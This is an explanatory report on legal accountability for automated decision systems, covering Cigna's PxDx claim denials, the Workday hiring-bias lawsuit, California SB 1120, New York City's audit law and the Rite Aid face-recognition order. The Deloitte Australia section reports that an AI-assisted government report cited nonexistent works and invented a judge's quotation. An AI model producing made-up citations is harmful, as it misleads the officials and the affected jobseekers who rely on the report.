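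From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply new product liability rules that expressly treat software, including AI, as a product. Under these rules, people injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence, and a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The rules cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so they won't help someone who lost a job or a loan.

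### The moral crumple zone

Reviewers may still take the blame for systems they barely control. Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, summarises the idea: in a highly automated system, the nearest human can absorb the moral and legal responsibility, by accident or by design, which protects the technology. The University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* adds that keeping a "human in the loop" is supposed to guarantee that human judgement can overrule automation, but in practice control is spread among many people and organisations.

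Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, a reposted newspaper column, applies the term to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France jet and the safety driver in an Uber test car. The Uber case fits the term well. In 2018 the car, driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Accident investigators criticised both Uber's safety practices and the driver. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber settled with the victim's family soon after the crash.

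Civil courts can hold a company partly liable for a system it designed even when a person was supposed to be supervising it. In August 2025, a Florida jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault for a crash in which a car on Autopilot killed a woman after its driver reached for a dropped phone. The jury assigned the other 67% to the driver. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal.

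Elish's idea therefore describes criminal cases and public blame better than who pays compensation. Claimants have good reasons to pursue the organisation, which has more money than the reviewer and usually owes them the legal duty. But even if the organisation pays the claim, it can still dismiss the reviewer, and newspapers can still name them.

### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per case

More than a decade ago, the US health insurer Cigna built PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", a system that checks whether Cigna accepts a test or treatment for a given diagnosis. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors signed the resulting denials in batches without opening patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

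Careful review would have defeated the system's purpose. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to deny them. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It estimated that the change would let it deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. A doctor's full review of each claim would probably have cost more than it saved.

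Cigna's other internal controls did not stop this. A former official who helped conceive the programme said some executives had wondered whether it was legal, and that the legal department approved it. Medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. One denied 121,000 claims in two months. ProPublica named that doctor and two others, exposing them in the way Elish describes, although Cigna had designed the process and set the pace.

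Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes the company's position that PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost treatments and uses neither AI nor an algorithm. Cigna also says it doesn't deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. The patient may still receive the bill. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose $350 blood test Cigna refused to cover, appealed to the company, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. An independent reviewer then found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

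Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary, and Cigna argued that its process met this promise. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan. The judge also observed that, on the patients' account, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

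At this stage the judge had to assume that most of the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna did. He also dismissed the PxDx claims of three of the six plaintiffs, because Cigna provided evidence that it had not used PxDx on them and they had none to the contrary. Another plaintiff said he had learned of the system from ProPublica's article, years after his denial. Patients can hardly challenge a review process if they don't know whether it was used on their claim.

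In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". One of the remaining plaintiffs left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two. Later that month, the parties reported in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether the plaintiffs may represent a larger class of patients. The court had scheduled a trial for November 2027, more than four years after the lawsuit began. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

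### California's answer, SB 1120

California already required a licensed health professional to make any denial based on medical necessity. When an insurer uses software, *California SB 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, requires that professional to review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. The software itself may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity.

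The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" and includes reviews after treatment. An insurer with a system like PxDx would therefore gain little by arguing that the system isn't an algorithm or that the patient had already received care. The state can inspect the tool, and insurers must periodically review its performance and results. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) also reminds insurers that they may not use such tools to discriminate, directly or indirectly.

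SB 1120 sets no minimum time per case and doesn't specify what share of wrong denials reviewers must catch. A doctor who glanced at all the required material could claim to have considered it, though a 1.2-second review would be hard to defend. The law requires a health plan's denial notice to the treating doctor to give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so the doctor can question that person. The state imposes its administrative penalties on the plan, so naming an individual doesn't relieve the company of responsibility. State insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law governs those.

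### Workday: suing the vendor

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and says he was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, according to his complaint. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. The case includes claims of *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it.

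American employment discrimination laws mainly bind employers. Mobley argues that Workday acted as the employers' agent because they handed it part of the work of choosing applicants. The court allowed this theory to proceed in 2024. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes the decision partly to the court's wish to avoid gaps in liability. Without the theory, such a gap could arise if a vendor said its customers made the decisions and they said they had relied on its software.

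The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported Mobley's argument. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the agency later deleted the AI guidance it had cited. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws. The order did not end Mobley's private lawsuit. In May, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* (2025), Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age claim.

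According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, a view two federal appeals courts have taken. The age claim was still before the court in November. Employment lawyer Heather Bussing summarised the effect of the judge's March 2026 order as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

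In a more important ruling in June, the judge allowed claims under California law even from people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state, according to lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. The plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and ran its screening tools from its California headquarters. The judge also held that an employer's agent can be directly liable under that law for its own discrimination. She dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had raised it too late.

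On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim, and to refuse to certify further classes that could include millions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" at issue. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features, that each customer chooses whether and how to use them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. No court has decided whether the tools discriminated.

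Workday's defence relies on the employers' role in each decision. It is strong if recruiters read the applications and regularly disagreed with the software, but much weaker if they rejected people in bulk after seeing a score (see the section on meaningful review). The evidence is split between Workday's logs and the records of many employers. If the judge breaks up the group, applicants would have to sue individually, and few could afford to gather that evidence for one rejected application.

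### Deloitte Australia: an outsider checks the footnotes

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to provide an outside check on a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers, for example by pausing their benefits. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI 'made up citations' in report* describes the work as an "independent assurance review".

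The Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the report on 4 July 2025. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited nonexistent academic works and quoted words that a Federal Court judge had never written. He told journalists about the errors, according to Fortune (2025). Emails released by the department show that a media enquiry about an academic's concerns led a senior official to demand an answer from Deloitte by the end of that day.

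A revised version of Deloitte's report appeared in early October with the firm's admission that it had used AI. The revision removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and rewrote the reference list, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). CFO Dive puts the refund at more than A$97,000, roughly 22% of the original contract value of about A$440,000. The dispute seems to have ended without a court ruling.

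Nonexistent references are among the easier AI errors to find, because a reader can search for the title. Neither Deloitte's checks before delivery nor the department's before publication caught them all. Rudge found them because he knew the field and the report was public. If the department had kept the report internal, as organisations do with most consultants' work, it might have relied on the invented quotation for years. Deloitte paid the refund to the department, its customer. The jobseekers whose benefits depended on the system had no contract with Deloitte and received nothing from the settlement.

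### What a compliance programme earns in law

A company that had good controls before something went wrong can often expect a smaller punishment. The US Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (September 2024) tells prosecutors to ask whether a programme is well designed, has enough resources and power, and works in practice. The guidance also covers AI, including how the company monitors its systems and what baseline of human decision-making it uses to assess them. A centre of excellence can answer these questions better with records of refusals, tests and corrected errors than with a policy alone.

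Under the federal sentencing guidelines, an effective compliance programme can reduce a company's fine. Judges calculate a base fine and multiply it according to a culpability score, which starts at five points. An effective programme subtracts three points. If the base fine is $10 million and nothing else changes the score, the fine range falls from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. The company generally loses the reduction if it unreasonably delays reporting the offence, and often if senior managers took part.

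Courts have almost never granted this reduction. The US Sentencing Commission's 2022 review of the guidelines counted 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992, of which 11 received it. The figure doesn't prove that good programmes are rare, because prosecutors may decline to charge the companies that have them. In May 2025 the department's criminal division promised not to prosecute companies that respond to their own misconduct by reporting it, cooperating fully and fixing the problem, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. These companies must still give up their illegal profits.

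Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, shareholders can also sue directors who in bad faith fail to set up any system for monitoring major risks, or ignore the warnings it produces. These cases, named after the 1996 *Caremark* decision, are hard to win. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let one proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people. Managers had safety manuals and had dealt with inspectors, but the board had no process of its own for hearing about food safety. By analogy, the directors of a company that depends on AI for dangerous work should receive regular reports about it. Any damages would normally go to the company, not to the people its AI harmed.

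European data protection authorities must also consider an organisation's technical and organisational measures when they set a fine. This lowers the fine but does not make the conduct lawful.

Full defences exist but are narrower. In Britain, a large organisation can avoid conviction for failing to prevent fraud by its staff if it had reasonable prevention procedures. In Texas, a law in force since January 2026 lets a company avoid liability for AI violations if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's AI risk framework or a similar one. Such rules encourage companies to look for problems, but they also make it more important for outsiders to be able to tell a real review from a staged one.

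### The case for relying on companies' own controls

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the main argument for giving internal controls legal weight in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A government can require a particular technology or a result, such as a maximum level of pollution. Under *management-based regulation*, it instead requires companies to study their own risks, write a plan and follow it. They argue that this approach suits industries where companies differ widely and regulators can't easily measure the results.

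A hospital's scan reader and a recruiter's ranking tool fail in different ways, and their owners know more about those failures than a legislator does. A rule that prescribes a particular test may also be out of date within a year. The quality management duties in the EU AI Act and the safety frameworks in California's SB 53 are both largely management-based, meaning that they require companies to set up their own processes for controlling risk.

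Food safety offers some evidence that requiring companies to run internal controls can work. In the 1990s the US government began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify the points where contamination could occur, set limits at each one and monitor them. Salmonella in chickens roughly halved in the first years of government testing under the new rules. But the same rules also set maximum Salmonella rates, and government staff took the samples, so the improvement can't be credited to the companies' plans alone.

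Evidence on toxic chemicals isolates the effect of planning more clearly. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear compared factories in states that required them to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals with factories in other states. Most of the laws did not oblige companies to carry out their plans, but reported releases still fell by roughly 30% more where the laws applied, although the effect seemed to fade after about six years. One explanation is that companies found savings once they had to look for them. Factories reported their own releases, so some of the drop could reflect changes in reporting.

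A company saves money by wasting less of a chemical, so its interests partly match the public's. Cigna's incentives conflicted with the public's interests. Planning rules probably work best where a company gains from finding the problem. An employer that has already filled a job gains little from finding good applicants whom its software wrongly rejected.

### Cosmetic compliance and judicial deference

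In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Kimberly Krawiec argues that internal compliance structures are often window dressing, and she found little evidence that they deter misconduct. If courts and regulators reward a company for having a programme but can't judge its quality, the company has a reason to buy the cheapest one that looks convincing. Lawyers, consultants and compliance staff also gain when the law calls for more programmes. The misconduct continues, and companies pass the cost of the paperwork on to the public.

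Lauren Edelman and colleagues studied 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 in *When Organizations Rule* (2011). They found that judges increasingly treated structures such as grievance procedures and anti-discrimination policies as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether they worked. Companies had invented many of these *symbolic structures*, as Edelman calls them, in response to vague laws, and the courts then adopted the companies' idea of compliance. Published opinions are a small and unusual share of disputes, but the study shows that courts don't always examine internal controls closely.

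The judge in the Cigna case looked closely at the doctor's approval that Cigna offered as evidence of medical review, and refused to accept it as enough. The health plan explicitly promised a doctor's decision, and journalists had already published the time spent per case, two advantages that other judges may lack. A rejected job applicant usually has neither a written promise that a person will decide nor a figure for how long that person took.

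### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, leaves much of its application to the companies it covers. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, much as Kaya and Bogers did for Jobindex. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although it would risk a discrimination lawsuit. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so they would not reveal the age bias that the plaintiffs suing Workday allege.

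The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of the tool meets this test. A company whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can conclude that it needs no audit, and outsiders can't see how the recruiters weigh the score.

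For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators pose as job seekers and look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that people made their decisions. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is lawful. Employers with poor audit results also had an incentive to conclude that the law did not cover them.

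In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in two years. Three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

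Fines start at $500 and rise to as much as $1,500 per violation. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so 100 days with an unaudited tool could cost $149,000. The main weakness was that the city relied mostly on complaints, and applicants can't complain about software they don't know a company is using. A public register of the tools, with each employer's reason for treating a tool as exempt, would at least give officials and researchers something to check.

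### What outside enforcement adds, and where it fails

Outside enforcement gives people information that an organisation would not choose to share. The Cigna plaintiffs obtained millions of pages because a court could compel the company to produce them, although much of what companies hand over in a lawsuit stays confidential. SB 1120 lets California's regulators inspect an insurer's software before any patient sues. This access is closer to a bank examiner's and doesn't depend on a patient guessing that software was involved.

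An authority can also stop an organisation from using a system it wants to keep. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission did this to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition software wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Employees received the alerts and decided how to respond, so a human was in the loop, but the commission said staff had followed, searched and publicly accused innocent people. It blamed the company for failing to test the software's accuracy and train its employees properly. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms it had developed from them.

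Sanctions can change a company's financial incentive to accept weak review. If a careful review costs $200 and a wrongful denial saves $135, the company has no financial reason to review carefully unless it expects to pay for wrongful denials. Counting only the $200 saved on review, a $10,000 penalty would change this only if the company expected to be caught in more than about 2% of such cases, and in New York the chance seems to have been far lower.

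Enforcement is slow and can change with the government. PxDx had been running for more than ten years before the public learned of it, and the EEOC withdrew its AI guidance while the Workday case was under way. Officials may also lack the staff or knowledge to recognise a violation, as the difference between one case and 17 in New York suggests.

Punishing an organisation doesn't necessarily help the people it harmed. New York's fines go to the city, and the Rite Aid order did not undo the harm to people falsely accused in front of other shoppers. Van Terheyden got his $350 back because he was a doctor, recognised a poor decision and kept appealing for months. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Unless a regulator or a class action reopens cases for people who never complained, most people with valid claims will have paid the bills themselves.
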